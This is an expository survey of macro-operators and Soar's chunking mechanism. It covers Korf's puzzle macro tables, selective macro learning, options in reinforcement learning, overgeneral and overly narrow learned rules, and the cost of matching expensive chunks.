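Korf's program finds all the macros in one search, starting from the solved puzzle. It tries sequences of moves and checks which pieces they leave in place. DLUR, for example, leaves the blank and tile 1 in place but moves tile 2 to square 4. Its inverse, LDRU, moves tile 2 to square 3 instead. Each sequence undoes the other, so DLUR is a macro for bringing tile 2 home from square 3, and LDRU is a macro for bringing it home from square 4.

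The search only has to go half as deep as the longest macro. From the solved puzzle, DL and LD both take the blank to square 3 and leave tile 1 in place. Doing DL and then undoing LD with UR therefore returns the blank and tile 1 to their starting positions. This gives the four-move macro DLUR from a search two moves deep. With b choices at each step, the work of finding a macro of length d falls from about bᵈ to about bᵈᐟ².

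For the full Rubik's Cube, the search left seven of the 238 places in the table empty when it reached its limit. The program filled these by joining macros it had already found, so some were longer than necessary. The whole process took less than 15 minutes on an early-1980s computer. Korf showed that, in general, learning a complete table takes about as much search as solving one instance with the same subgoals and no macros.

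### Longer solutions

The solutions are much longer than they need to be. Korf's *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* gives an average of 22 moves for the best solutions to the Eight Puzzle, while the table's solutions average about 40. On the 2×2×2 cube, the macros take 27 turns on average, while the shortest solutions average 8.76. Each macro is the shortest way to place one more piece, at least where the search found it directly, but the shortest solution to the whole puzzle usually doesn't place the pieces one by one.

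The order of the pieces can make this worse. When Korf deliberately chose a bad order for the Eight Puzzle, the average rose to 58 moves, but on the 2×2×2 cube, 25 random orders gave similar results.

People don't find the shortest solutions either. In an experiment that Korf cites, ten people averaged 38 moves on the Eight Puzzle. In an informal survey, ten people who could solve the full Rubik's Cube averaged 125 turns, compared with 86 for the macros.

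### Soar's version without stored sequences

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell obtained the same behaviour from Soar in the mid-1980s by giving it similar subgoals for the Eight Puzzle. Korf described their technique as "more general, but less powerful" than his own. Soar learned separate rules instead of storing sequences. Each rule was a preference for one move in one kind of situation, and the rules produced a sequence when they fired one after another.

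Soar would produce the sequence DLUR with four separate rules, one for each move. The first would prefer D when the blank is in the centre, tile 1 is in place and tile 2 is on square 3. That move takes the blank to square 2, where the second rule would prefer L, and the other two would then prefer U and R. Each move creates the situation that the next rule tests for.

One advantage of using a separate rule for each move is that sequences can share their endings. Of Korf's seven macros for tile 1, three end in RDLU and the other four end in DRUL. The seven macros contain 52 moves, but the blank and tile 1 pass through only 28 combinations of positions. If each rule tested only the positions of these two pieces, 28 rules could therefore replace all seven macros. The rules would still work if someone moved a tile halfway through, as long as they covered the new position, whereas a program running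 a stored sequence would continue with moves meant for a different board.

On the other hand, a person can read DLUR in Korf's table and check what it does. To find the same sequence in Soar, they would have to work out the order in which the rules fire, and a newly learned rule could change the sequence even if the old rules stayed the same. Separate rules can also apply in situations that didn't come up when Soar learned them (see the next section).

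### What macros cost an ordinary search

Korf's program never has to choose between macros, because the table gives it exactly one. Many problems have no such table. In peg solitaire, for example, a peg can jump only if it has a peg next to it and a hole beyond, so the pegs cannot be handled one at a time. A program can still learn macros for these problems, but it has to consider them alongside the ordinary moves at every step of its search.

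Suppose there are three possible moves in every state and the solution takes 12 moves. The solution is then one of 3¹² = 531,441 paths of that length. If the program learns nine macros of four moves each, it has 12 choices at each step instead of three. Whether this helps depends on how much of the solution the macros cover:

| Macros in the solution | Steps in the solution | Paths with that many steps |
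|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | 12³ = 1,728 |
| Two, plus four single moves | 6 | 12⁶ = 2,985,984 |
| One, plus eight single moves | 9 | 12⁹ ≈ 5.2 billion |
| None | 12 | 12¹² ≈ 8.9 trillion |

If three macros make up the whole solution, the number of paths falls by a factor of about 300. But if two macros cover eight of the twelve moves, the solution takes six steps, and there are more than five times as many paths as without macros. In general, with b moves and m macros, there are (b + m)ˢ paths of s steps. In this example, macros reduce the number of paths only if they shorten the solution to five steps or fewer.

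The averages are even worse, because the losses are much larger than the gains. If the macros are useless for even one problem in ten million, that problem adds more paths than the macros save on all the others.

These figures assume that the program tries every path and that there is only one solution. A program can avoid much of the extra work by recognizing states it has already visited, since a macro never leads anywhere that single moves could not. It may also find a longer solution that uses its macros. But if it has to find the shortest solution, it cannot simply join macros together, because the shortest path from A to B followed by the shortest path from B to C may not be the shortest path from A to C.

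### Learning only some of the macros

Storing fewer macros limits their overhead. Steven Minton's *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem Solving* (1985) describes MORRIS, a program that stored only the plan fragments it used often and those that had helped solve difficult problems even though their first steps seemed to make no progress. A heuristic would steer the program away from fragments of the second kind, so there is more to gain from storing them. In Minton's comparison, MORRIS did better than a program that saved every fragment.

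*A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-operators* (Iba, 1989) describes MACLEARN, a program that looked for similar sequences and was tested on peg solitaire and sliding-tile puzzles. It used best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far. In peg solitaire, where the aim is to remove all the pegs but one, it rated a state higher if the pegs formed fewer separate groups, and broke ties using the number of groups of holes and the number of pegs. The rating sometimes has to fall before it can rise again. When MACLEARN reached a peak in the ratings, it proposed the moves since the previous peak as a macro, so that it could cross a similar dip in one step the next time.

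It then filtered out duplicates, macros of more than seven jumps, and macros that left their pegs in more than one group. After training, a person could run another filter that deleted every macro that had never been part of a solution.

Iba gave MACLEARN five peg-solitaire problems of increasing difficulty, ending with the full board of 32 pegs. It solved none of the three hardest without macros, but solved all five when it could use macros from the easier problems. The last filter then deleted 15 macros and left 11 operators, including the ordinary jump. With these, MACLEARN solved the full board in seven steps and explored only eight states.

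The macros could also do harm. MACLEARN solved the second problem in 15 seconds when it started with no macros and learned as it went, but took 179 seconds when it started with the macros from the first problem. Deleting the unused macros removed most of this delay. Without the filter for separate groups of pegs, a few unhelpful macros misdirected the search on the full board, and the program never solved it.

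On the sliding-tile puzzles, the result depended on a small difference in when MACLEARN proposed a macro. One version proposed a macro as soon as a possible next state had a lower rating. Practice on easier puzzles then made the Fifteen Puzzle slower to solve, and the program failed on the Twenty-Four Puzzle. The other version proposed one only when the search had to continue from a lower-rated state, which produced fewer proposals. After practice on three smaller puzzles, this version had 11 operators and solved the Twenty-Four Puzzle without backtracking. The same operators solved 20 more random arrangements.

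Iba points out that these macros also work on boards of other sizes, whereas Korf's table is valid for only one size and one goal. But Korf could prove that his table was complete, and Iba had no such guarantee.

### Changing the search instead

A program can also avoid most of the extra work macros create by using hill-climbing, in which it takes the first move that leads to a better-rated state and never goes back to try the others. Extra macros then add moves to test at each step but don't multiply the number of paths. With 12 choices at each of 12 steps, the program tests at most 144 moves.

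Hill-climbing gets stuck wherever every move makes the rating worse or leaves it the same. Micro-Hillary, a program from the late 1990s, learned macros only for these places. When it got stuck, it searched for a route to any better-rated state and stored that route as a macro. It generated its own practice problems and stopped once it had solved 50 in a row without learning anything new.

For the Fifteen Puzzle, the program learned about 14 macros on average, none longer than 18 moves. With them, it tested 688 moves per puzzle instead of about 221,600. Its solutions were about 150 moves long, while the shortest possible solutions average 53. When the program instead stored any sequence that began with no apparent progress, much as MORRIS did, it collected 42 macros and needed twice as much work to solve a puzzle. When it stored routes from one sticking point to the next, as MACLEARN did,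 it learned about 100 macros with an average length of 110 moves, and learning them took 45 times as much work.

The rating mattered even more than the choice of routes. The figures above come from a rating that favors placing the tiles row by row. When Micro-Hillary instead used the sum of all the tiles' distances from their goals, it learned 730 macros and did 17 times as much work per puzzle, even though that sum is a much better guide for best-first search without macros. A program that can place the tiles in any order gets stuck in many different ways, but one that always places them in the same order keeps returning to the same few kinds of difficulty, so a macro it has learned is likely to be useful again.

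With the row-by-row rating, Micro-Hillary could also go from smaller puzzles to larger ones. It learned most of its macros on three-by-three and four-by-four boards, one or two more on five-by-five boards, and none on larger ones. One set of macros learned this way solved puzzles of up to 50 by 50 squares, and a proof confirms that the set is enough for a board of any size.

The program's test for when to stop learning, fifty successes in a row, was less reliable. In the Towers of Hanoi, each additional disk requires longer macros, so the program should never have stopped. It stopped after seven or eight disks because its practice problems hardly ever required moving the largest disk, so fifty successes were no evidence that it could solve problems that did.

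### Macro-actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying out actions and receiving rewards. It can also use macros, which researchers call macro-actions or options. An option is usually more flexible than a stored sequence because it can choose each step according to the current state and has its own rule for when to stop.

Macros still affect which states the program visits here, even though it doesn't search through all the possible paths. For example, suppose an agent on an open 11 by 11 grid can take single steps in four directions, or use four macro-actions that each carry it straight to a wall. If it chooses at random among all eight, at least half of its choices end at a wall, although only 40 of the 121 squares are next to one. It will soon find a reward near the edge, but may take longer to find one in the middle.

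In *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (1998), McGovern and Sutton found that macro-actions of this kind could speed up learning or slow it down, depending on whether they suited the task. Part of the effect came from changing how the agent explored. Macro-actions also let the agent learn more quickly that a distant state is valuable, because a single update can link the first and last states of a long sequence of moves.

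In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Jong, Hester and Stone looked more closely at exploration and found that the standard ways of adding options helped only in limited circumstances. An option that would help an agent that already knows the task can hinder one that is still learning it, if the option keeps taking the agent away from places it has yet to explore.

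## When a learned rule transfers, and when it is too narrow or too broad

A macro that does not suit a problem wastes time, but every move in it is still legal. A learned rule can do more damage because it supplies a conclusion that may be wrong in a new situation.

*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, evaluates learned rules by generality and correctness. A rule is more general if it applies to a larger range of similar situations. It is correct if it produces exactly the results that the original problem solving would have produced. In principle, a programmer can test correctness by preventing the rule from firing. Soar should then reach an impasse, repeat in a subgoal the reasoning from which it learned the rule, and arrive at the same result.

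Overgeneral rules are all incorrect by this standard, because they can fire where the original problem solving would never have taken place. A rule can also be incorrect because it fires in the right situations but produces the wrong result. An overspecific rule can meet the standard every time it fires, but it seldom fires.

The blocking test compares a rule with the reasoning that produced it, so a rule can pass even when that reasoning is mistaken. The earlier Eight Puzzle chunk, which prefers any move that puts a tile on its goal square, passes even on boards where that move is a blunder, because the reasoning in the subgoal would have led to the same move. Each test also covers only one situation. Repeating the situation in which Soar learned the chunk is not very informative, so a tester has to look for situations that differ from it in ways that might matter.

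Soar's developers have planned to automate the test, but nobody has implemented the feature yet. The reference page for Soar's *chunk* command, which controls learning, says the feature would hold back a matching chunk and wait for the impasse. If the subgoal then produced a duplicate of the chunk, Soar would record how much time and how many decision cycles the subgoal had taken. If there was no impasse or no duplicate, Soar would flag the chunk.

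### What a chunk leaves out

A chunk's conditions test only the facts that backtracing finds contributed to its result, so the chunk can still apply when everything else about the situation is different. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) calls this implicit generalization. Soar generalizes without comparing examples or deciding which features are important.

Soar can ignore a feature only if working memory stores it separately. Suppose working memory held the Eight Puzzle board as a single vector, a list of nine values in a fixed order: 1, 2, 3, 8, blank, 4, 7, 6, 5. If rules could only test the whole list, a chunk that depended on the position of the blank would also depend on the positions of all the tiles, so it would apply to only one board out of 181,440.

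A programmer could split the list into nine named slots. A chunk could then test only the slots the reasoning used, for instance by checking that slot 5 is blank and slot 6 contains tile 4. But the original chunking algorithm kept names like "slot 5" as constants, so a chunk learned in one corner of the board would not apply in another.

Storing the tiles and the squares as separate objects is much better. One set of facts then links each tile to its square, and another links neighbouring squares. Chunking replaces the labels of these objects with variables, so a chunk might apply whenever any tile is on any square next to the blank.

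The macro RDLU moves tile 1 into the top left corner from the square to the right of the corner. If the tile is on the square below the corner instead, the macro is DRUL, the mirror image of RDLU along the diagonal. Korf's table has to store both, but in Soar, four rules that produce RDLU will also produce DRUL if they test only which squares are neighbours. Steier and colleagues report that Soar's rules carried over to symmetric positions, although nobody had given Soar explicit knowledge of symmetry.

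They also measured the effect on the whole macro table. Without any sharing between macros, Soar would have needed 230 rules to encode the Eight Puzzle's 35 macros. It needed only 61, because the rules ignored the tiles not yet in place and still worked when the pattern was reflected, rotated or moved elsewhere on the board. Given the right problems, Soar learned all 61 rules in three trials, even though each solution uses at most seven macros, one for each piece, and three solutions therefore use at most 21 of the 35. In the three-disk Towers of Hanoi, Soar encoded six macros, containing 22 moves in total, in eight rules after a single trial.

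Rules can carry over to different goals in the same way. A rule that tests whether a tile is on its goal square can apply to any tile, whether it is the 1 or the 6. One set of such rules could therefore serve for all 40,320 goal arrangements with the blank in the centre, as long as Soar fills the squares in the same order. If the goal has the blank in a corner, Soar would need at least some new rules, because each macro has to return the blank to its goal square, and a corner has only two neighbours while the centre has four.

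Transfer was weaker on larger tasks. Steier and colleagues counted the decision cycles that chunking saved in R1-Soar, which configured computers, and in Cypress-Soar, which designed sorting algorithms:

| | R1-Soar | Cypress-Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same run | 1.7 to 3.6 times fewer | Almost 70% fewer |
| Same task again | 20 to 200 times fewer | 90–97% fewer |
| Different task | Little effect | Up to 20% fewer |

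The large savings in the middle row mostly show that Soar can remember a solution. The last row is a better measure of generality. Cypress-Soar saved work on a new algorithm when it shared a part with an earlier one. For example, insertion sort, quicksort and mergesort all return a list unchanged if it has one item or none. Once Soar had designed this part for one algorithm, it could reuse the chunk for the others.

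Ignoring some details of a task during problem solving can make the resulting chunks more general. In one experiment with R1-Soar, researchers left details such as the width of the computer modules out of the look-ahead search. The chunks could not depend on the omitted details, so they applied more widely. Two such simplifications reduced the number of decision cycles by 75%, learning alone reduced it by 60%, and the combination reduced it by 77%. But if a module's width determines whether it fits, a chunk learned without widths can recommend a module that doesn't fit. The blocking test wouldn't reveal this error if the subgoal left out the widths again.

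### Rules that are too narrow

Soar's original chunking algorithm kept numbers and other values fixed, so its chunks could be extremely narrow. A program that subtracts numbers column by column learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 but eight in Soar 9.6, which has a new chunking algorithm.

The Soar manual prints a rule from each version. The older one would come from a problem such as 500 − 127. To subtract 7 from 0 in the right-hand column, the program has to borrow, but the next column also has a 0. It therefore borrows from the 5, which becomes 4. The middle 0 becomes 9, the right-hand 0 becomes 10, and 10 − 7 = 3. In words, the old chunk is:

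*If the current column is 0 minus 7, and the next top digit was 0 and is now 9, and the one after that was 5 and is now 4, then write 3.*

This is no use for 600 − 127, although the steps are the same and the digit to write is still 3. The newer chunk is:

*If the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, and the next top digit is less than 1, and the one after that is at least 1, and borrowing has changed those two digits accordingly, then add 10 to the top digit, subtract the bottom digit and write the result.*

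There are 45 pairs of digits in which the top one is smaller, and nine possible values for the digit that lends. The new chunk therefore covers 405 combinations, compared with one for the old chunk.

Soar 9.4 could not have learned the second rule because it kept only a record of the facts that had matched. The record contained the 5 but didn't show whether the rule that matched it required a 5 or would have accepted any digit from 1 to 9, so keeping the 5 was the safe choice.

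The new algorithm, explanation-based behavior summarization (EBBS), also records the rules that fired, with their variables and tests, and uses them to work out which values in a chunk must be the same. The manual calls a set of variables that refer to the same thing an identity. Two occurrences of a variable in one rule share an identity. If one rule creates a fact and another tests it, the variables in corresponding positions also share an identity. Variables don't share an identity just because two rules use the same name for them or because they happen to have the same value.

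In 500 − 127, for example, the top digits of the right-hand and middle columns are both 0. The reasoning doesn't require them to be equal, so they become different variables in the chunk. The 7 appears twice, once as the bottom digit and once in the stored fact that 10 − 7 = 3. These must match because the program needs the subtraction fact for that digit, so they become the same variable. Other values stay fixed. If a rule specifically tests that the operation is subtraction, the chunk must test for it too.

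Soar assigns identities as the rules fire, then corrects them during backtracing by joining two identities if a connection between rules shows that they must be the same. STRIPS had merged the parameters of the robot's plan in much the same way.

The old algorithm also never gave a chunk two conditions that had matched the same fact. EBBS keeps both, because the reasons for them may differ and they might match different facts in another situation. This is unnecessary in a blocks world with only one gripper, for example, where two conditions about a gripper will always match the same one. A programmer can tell Soar that there is only one gripper, and Soar will then merge the conditions.

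A rule with more variables can match more situations where it gives the wrong result. If Soar simply replaced the digits with variables, the chunk might also fire on 8 − 3, add 10 to the 8 and write 15. EBBS prevents this by storing every test that the original rules applied to a variable, such as the test that the top digit is smaller than the bottom one. It adds these tests to the chunk as constraints, even if they were on facts inside the subgoal. The old algorithm needed them less because its fixed values had already passed the tests.

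EBBS can still produce narrow rules when the reasoning includes a calculation. Suppose one rule in a subgoal adds two numbers, and another returns the total if it is less than 5. A condition in a Soar rule cannot contain a calculation, so no single rule can require two numbers to add up to less than 5. Soar has to keep the numbers fixed, so a chunk learned from 1 + 2 works only for 1 + 2. Soar would need 15 such chunks to cover every ordered pair of non-negative whole numbers with a total below 5. The subtraction program avoids the problem because it stores its arithmetic as a table of facts, which conditions can test.

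A chunk can also be too narrow because Soar had to repair it. Soar makes this repair when a rule in the subgoal uses a structure that has already become a result, but refers to it in a way that only makes sense inside the subgoal. Soar finds the shortest chain of facts that leads to the structure from outside the subgoal, and adds that chain to the chunk's conditions. The original reasoning didn't depend on that chain, but the chunk won't fire if the same structure can later be reached only by another route.

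A chunk that is too narrow usually does little harm. When it fails to match, Soar reaches an impasse, works out the answer again and learns another chunk, which takes some extra work and adds a rule. An overgeneral chunk is harder to correct because it fires and supplies an answer, so there may be no impasse to make Soar repeat the original reasoning and expose the error.

### Rules that are too broad or otherwise wrong

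In 1986, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell analysed why Soar sometimes learned overgeneral rules. As Steier and colleagues summarize it, they started from the premise that a chunk is correct only if its conditions include every relevant feature of the situation before the impasse. This is easy when the result depends only on the rules that fired in the subgoal, but difficult when the result also depends on how the problem solving went, for example on the fact that nothing was left to try.

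By 1987 the researchers believed they understood most, if not all, of the sources of overgeneral rules in Soar, but the current manual still describes several ways chunks can be wrong.

#### Choices guided by knowledge the rule omits

Suppose a robot has to leave a room. One rule proposes every door that leads to the corridor, and another ranks unlocked doors above locked ones. In a subgoal, the robot chooses door 2, which is unlocked, and returns it as the result. Backtracing follows the rule that proposed door 2 but may not follow the rule that ranked it. If it doesn't, the chunk will recommend any door to the corridor, even a locked one.

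Soar's designers originally expected rankings to affect only how quickly a program found a result. The rules that propose operators and test for the goal were supposed to guarantee that the result was correct. But programmers sometimes rank an operator as worst so that Soar will try it only after all the others. The resulting chunk then omits the fact that the others were tried first.

Soar has a setting that makes backtracing follow these rankings. The resulting chunks are more specific and may be more correct, but the extra analysis slows the program down. Without the setting, Soar follows only the rules that require or prohibit an operator.

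#### Random choices

If two doors are equally good, the robot might choose between them at random. A chunk based on this choice would always lead to the same door, whereas the original reasoning would sometimes lead to the other one. The chunk therefore fails the blocking test even if both doors are acceptable.

The same problem arises with numeric preferences, which Soar can adjust through reinforcement learning and which may lead to different choices on different occasions. Laird writes that Soar does not use chunking for these decisions. He and his colleagues plan to allow it once a program has enough experience that the chunk is very likely to be correct.

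#### Reasoning from absence

Now suppose the robot checks a route for hazards. Inside the subgoal, its rules create a note for each hazard they find. Another rule recommends the route if there are no notes. The first route is clear, so the robot recommends it and learns a chunk.

The chunk should require the route to be free of hazards. But when no hazard has been noted, Soar has no note to trace back, and it has no practical way of working out everything that would have produced one. It therefore leaves the condition out, and the chunk may then recommend a route with a hole in the floor.

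A programmer can avoid this by storing the notes outside the subgoal. Soar can then include the absence of a note as an ordinary condition. The notes become results, so Soar also learns chunks that create them.

#### Exhausting the options

Steier and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the highest number in a set. It compares each number in turn with the highest so far and stops when none are left. Given 3, 8 and 5, it correctly returns 8.

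Suppose a Soar program has to find the highest number in a set containing only 3 and 8. The answer depends on there being no other numbers, but the program discovers this only by reaching another impasse when it has nothing left to do. A rule that tests for that impasse doesn't test why it occurred. The chunk, which is the rule Soar learns, can therefore require that 8 be higher than 3 without requiring that there be no other numbers. If someone adds a 9 to the set, the chunk still matches and gives 8.

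To form a correct chunk, Soar would have to work out why no further rule could fire and include all those reasons in the chunk. Steier and colleagues considered this logically possible but computationally intractable, and using the resulting chunk could take more work than the original problem solving.

The programmer currently has to mark rules that depend on running out of options, a solution the Soar manual describes as "a bit of a hack". Soar then doesn't build a chunk from their results, or from later results that depend on them. If the programmer forgets the marker, Soar may still detect that a chunk has no conditions and reject it. But the result remains in working memory, and a later chunk that uses it will be overgeneral.

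#### Several reasons merged into one

Suppose a program manages a stockroom with three empty shelves. A rule in the subgoal fires once for each empty shelf, and each time it creates the same fact, that stock is low. Working memory stores this fact only once, so the next rule places one order.

The chunk connects the order directly to an empty shelf, so it matches all three shelves and places three orders. It fires in the right situation but produces too many results. A correct chunk would need a condition that at least one shelf is empty, however many are empty. If the programmer instead uses a fact stored outside the subgoal to record that stock is low, Soar can learn a separate rule that places a single order.

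#### Facts recalled from a changeable memory

Soar can retrieve facts from a long-term memory. While working on a subgoal, a robot might recall that the spare key is in the top drawer and conclude that it should open that drawer. Soar treats the recalled fact as part of the subgoal, so the chunk doesn't include it as a condition. If someone moves the key and the robot updates its memory, the chunk will still send it to the top drawer.

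Retrieval can cause problems for chunking even when the contents of memory haven't changed. When several memories fit a request, Soar retrieves the most active one, which depends partly on which memories it has used recently. Chunking has no access to the reasons for this choice, and the same request may retrieve a different memory next time.

Some programmers leave this condition out on purpose. A robot that learns a task from instructions should eventually be able to do it without them. If the robot stores the instructions in long-term memory and recalls them inside a subgoal, its chunks won't require the instructions to be present. The programmer must then make sure the rules also test the relevant features of the actual situation, or the chunks will be too broad.

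#### What Soar does about these problems

Chunking is off by default. If a user turns it on and leaves the other settings alone, Soar handles the six cases as follows.

| Source of error | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Rankings that the chunk omits | Probably allowed; the documentation is inconsistent |
| Random choices | The documentation is inconsistent |
| Absence of a fact in the subgoal | Allowed, but counted in Soar's learning statistics; the user can block it |
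| Exhausted options | Blocked if the programmer has marked the rule |
| Merged reasons | Allowed |
| Recalled facts | Allowed, but counted in the statistics |

Soar's documentation is inconsistent on both points, so anyone who relies on these rules would have to test the version they have. For rankings, the list of settings in the command reference shows the extra backtracing as on by default, but the explanation further down the page and the manual both give the default as off. For random choices, the manual describes a check that stops Soar from adding the chunk. According to the command reference, this check is one of several that are "not yet enabled", and Soar currently allows all the situations they cover.

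It makes sense not to block everything suspicious, because in some programs reasoning from absence is so common that blocking it would prevent Soar from learning any rules, including many that may be harmless. Laird describes EBBS as ensuring that chunks are correct relative to the original reasoning and as general as possible without being overgeneral. Because the manual describes exceptions, this is better understood as the design's aim than as a guarantee for every chunk.

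### When the domain theory is at fault

Even a perfect learning algorithm would reproduce any mistakes in its domain theory. Mitchell and colleagues distinguished three kinds of imperfect theory (incomplete, inconsistent and intractable), and each affects the learned rules differently.

DeJong and Mooney discuss an example in which a program learns to recognize cups. Its goal concept defines a cup as an open, stable, liftable vessel, and its training example is a light, red object with a handle. Suppose the domain theory includes a rule that an object is liftable if it is light and has a handle. The program can then explain why the example is liftable.

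This theory is incomplete because it leaves out cups that people can lift without a handle. The program can't explain such a cup and so learns nothing from it, which makes its idea of a cup too narrow. A missing requirement would make the idea too broad. If nothing in the theory requires a vessel to hold liquid, the program could prove that a small colander with a handle is a cup.

If the theory is inconsistent, the learned rule can depend on which explanation the program happens to find. In the earlier stacking example, the theory could give an end table two different weights, so one proof could show that a box is lighter than the table while another shows that it isn't. The program may learn a rule from the first proof without looking for the second.

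In their summary of explanation-based generalization, Davies and Murdock (2000) note that the method assumes a complete domain theory, which may be intractable because it is complete. A programmer can simplify the theory so that the program finishes its explanations in a reasonable time, but the simpler theory may omit something important, as with the module widths in R1-Soar.

In 1987, Steier and colleagues were working on a model of how children learn to predict which way a balance beam will tip. At first, children consider only the weights. Later they use distance from the centre to break ties, then roughly combine weight and distance, and eventually multiply the two to find the torque on each side.

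A program at the first stage could learn the rule that the heavier side goes down. Suppose a weight of 3 sits one unit left of the centre and a weight of 2 sits two units right of it. The rule predicts that the left side will go down, but the right side does, because its torque is 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 = 3 on the left. The program has to observe this result to discover the mistake. If the rule were merely blocked, the program would compare the weights again and make the same prediction. In the model, Soar uses failed predictions like this one to build new problem spaces, which take other features of the beam into account.

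## Learned rules that cost more to check than they save

A chunk can be correct, apply in many situations and still slow Soar down, because testing its conditions can take longer than the problem solving it replaces. Researchers call it the utility problem when learned knowledge slows a system down more than it speeds it up.

The savings reported for R1-Soar and Cypress-Soar are in decision cycles, which can become much longer as Soar learns, so the learned rules may still take more time to check than they save. *Some Chunks Are Expensive* (Tambe and Newell, 1988) described this effect, and Tambe and colleagues published a fuller study in 1990.

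### Fewer steps, but slower ones

Tambe and colleagues ran eight tasks before and after learning. They measured the number of steps and the time per step separately, counting each action a rule carried out as one step.

| Task | Steps | Time per step | Total matching time | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 6.53 times fewer | 6.7 times longer | About the same | 11 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21 times fewer | 17 times longer | 3.1 times longer | 3 |
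| Grid | 13.54 times fewer | 17 times longer | 1.2 times longer | 14 |
| Magic-square | 6.59 times fewer | 25 times longer | 4 times longer | 5 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times fewer | 1.1 times longer | 10.27 times shorter | 10 |
| Monkey and Bananas | 6.20 times fewer | 1.2 times longer | 5.16 times shorter | 4 |
| Waterjug | 9.13 times fewer | 1.8 times longer | 5.22 times shorter | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times fewer | 2.2 times longer | 5.04 times shorter | 14 |

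In the Magic-square task, Soar arranges numbers in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. After learning, it took less than a sixth as many steps, but each step took about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall. In the Syllogisms task, the steps became only slightly slower, so Soar kept nearly all of the benefit of taking fewer steps.

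The number of chunks Soar learned doesn't explain why it sped up on some tasks and slowed down on others. It became five times faster in Farmer after learning 14 chunks, but three chunks made it three times slower in 2-Queens.

Expensive chunks were uncommon. Of the several dozen tasks that researchers had tried in Soar, only the top four in the table had this problem, although three more cases turned up after the study. But the table understates how bad the problem could get, because the researchers had made these four tasks smaller. Soar could not have finished the full versions after learning. For example, 2-Queens is the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none can take another, reduced to two queens on a three-by-three board.

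### How a single rule becomes expensive

In the Grid task, Soar has to find a path between two points. Working memory stores each connection between neighbouring points as a separate fact. Suppose the goal is two points up and two to the right, and Soar reaches it in four moves. It can then learn this chunk:

*If the current position is x, and x connects to y, y to z, z to w and w to d, and the goal is d, then prefer the move from x to y.*

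The matcher fills in the variables one condition at a time:

1. There is one current position, so there is one value for x.
2. This point has four neighbours, which gives four partial matches for x and y.
3. Each neighbour has four neighbours of its own, including the point the path has just left. This gives 16 partial matches.
4. The next connection gives 64.
5. The last connection gives 256.
6. The goal condition keeps the six paths that end at the goal and discards the other 250.

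Matching the rule's four connections produces 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches, all in a single step. When Soar originally solved the problem, it considered only the four neighbours of its current position at each step, so the whole route took 16 matches.

The partial matches form a tree with one level for each condition. If each of D conditions can match B facts for every partial match above it, the total number of partial matches is B + B² + … + Bᴰ. The same sum gives the amount of work in a breadth-first search, and the matcher is carrying out a search. Rules could steer Soar's original search towards the goal, but the learned chunk replaces it with a search that no rule can influence, because the matcher always finds every match. Macros add choices to each step of an ordinary search, whereas the extra matching takes place before Soar has made any choice.

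Conditions that resemble one another can make the number grow even faster. When a tile moves in the Eight Puzzle, the contents of seven squares stay the same. Suppose a chunk has seven conditions for these squares that differ only in their variable names, and each must match a different square. The squares can then be assigned to the conditions in 7! = 5,040 ways. All of these assignments describe the same board, but the matcher treats each as a separate match.

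Matching a chunk is NP-hard in the worst case. No known algorithm can match every chunk in time that grows only as a polynomial of the chunk's size, and one that did would also solve a large class of other difficult problems in polynomial time. Conditions such as "x connects to y" can describe any network of points and links, so matching a chunk can require finding a copy of one network inside another, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

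The order of the conditions also matters. If the matcher in the grid example had tested the goal condition near the beginning, d would already have had a value when the matcher reached the last connection. That connection would have produced six partial matches instead of 256, for a total of 90. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program to find the best order for each chunk, which made the steps two to three times faster in the four tasks that learning had slowed. But the program could take an hour to order a single rule, and the steps were still much slower than before learning.

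The number of conditions was less important. Chunks averaged about 23 conditions in the tasks where they were slow to check and 18 in the others. Eight Puzzle chunks averaged 34 because they compared the current board with the goal for two possible moves. When the researchers added facts that recorded whether each tile was in place, the average fell to 22, but each step still took four times as long as before learning.

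### Allowing only one value per attribute

A Soar fact gives an object a value for some attribute. In the grid, each point has four values for the attribute "connected", one for each neighbour. Tambe and colleagues proposed a "unique-attribute representation", which allows an object only one value for each attribute. The programmer then has to replace "connected" with four attributes: up, down, left and right.

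Once the matcher has a value for x, at most one point can be above it, so each condition can extend a partial match in only one way. The work of matching a chunk therefore grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. The grid chunk now needs four partial matches instead of 340.

However, this chunk applies only when the path goes up, right, up and right. Four moves can lead to 25 different points, so Soar needs 25 chunks to cover the same problems as before. Together they need only 100 partial matches, because each chunk follows one path to one point, while the original chunk followed all 256 paths. The difference grows with path length. For ten-move paths, Soar would need 121 chunks and 1,210 partial matches, compared with about 1.4 million for the single general chunk.

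In the Eight Puzzle, learning with the original representation increased total running time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds. With unique attributes, learning reduced it from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, although Soar needed 86 chunks instead of 11. In Magic-square, Soar learned five chunks with either representation, but the final time was 18.7 seconds with the original and 2.7 seconds with unique attributes.

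These figures exclude the time spent learning the extra chunks, and the researchers had picked the additional practice problems by hand. So they also ran both versions on a series of 20 random Eight Puzzle problems, letting them learn as they went. The version with unique attributes needed more decision cycles but was faster on every problem.

Its chunks were still very general compared with rules that each cover only one case. By the researchers' count, five chunks could cover every choice between two moves in the original Eight Puzzle representation, and 60 could do so with unique attributes. If each rule covered only one pair of moves, on one board, with one goal, Soar would need about 320 billion rules. (The paper gives 8 million, but this leaves out a factor of 8! from its own formula.)

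Restricting Soar to unique attributes helps less on some tasks. Suppose Soar has to find a path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. There is only one path to each leaf, so a general chunk that covers every leaf does no unnecessary work. Under the restriction, Soar needs a separate chunk for each leaf, and matching a complete set takes as much work as matching the general chunk. But that work increases gradually as Soar meets new leaves, whereas the general chunk adds all of it at once.

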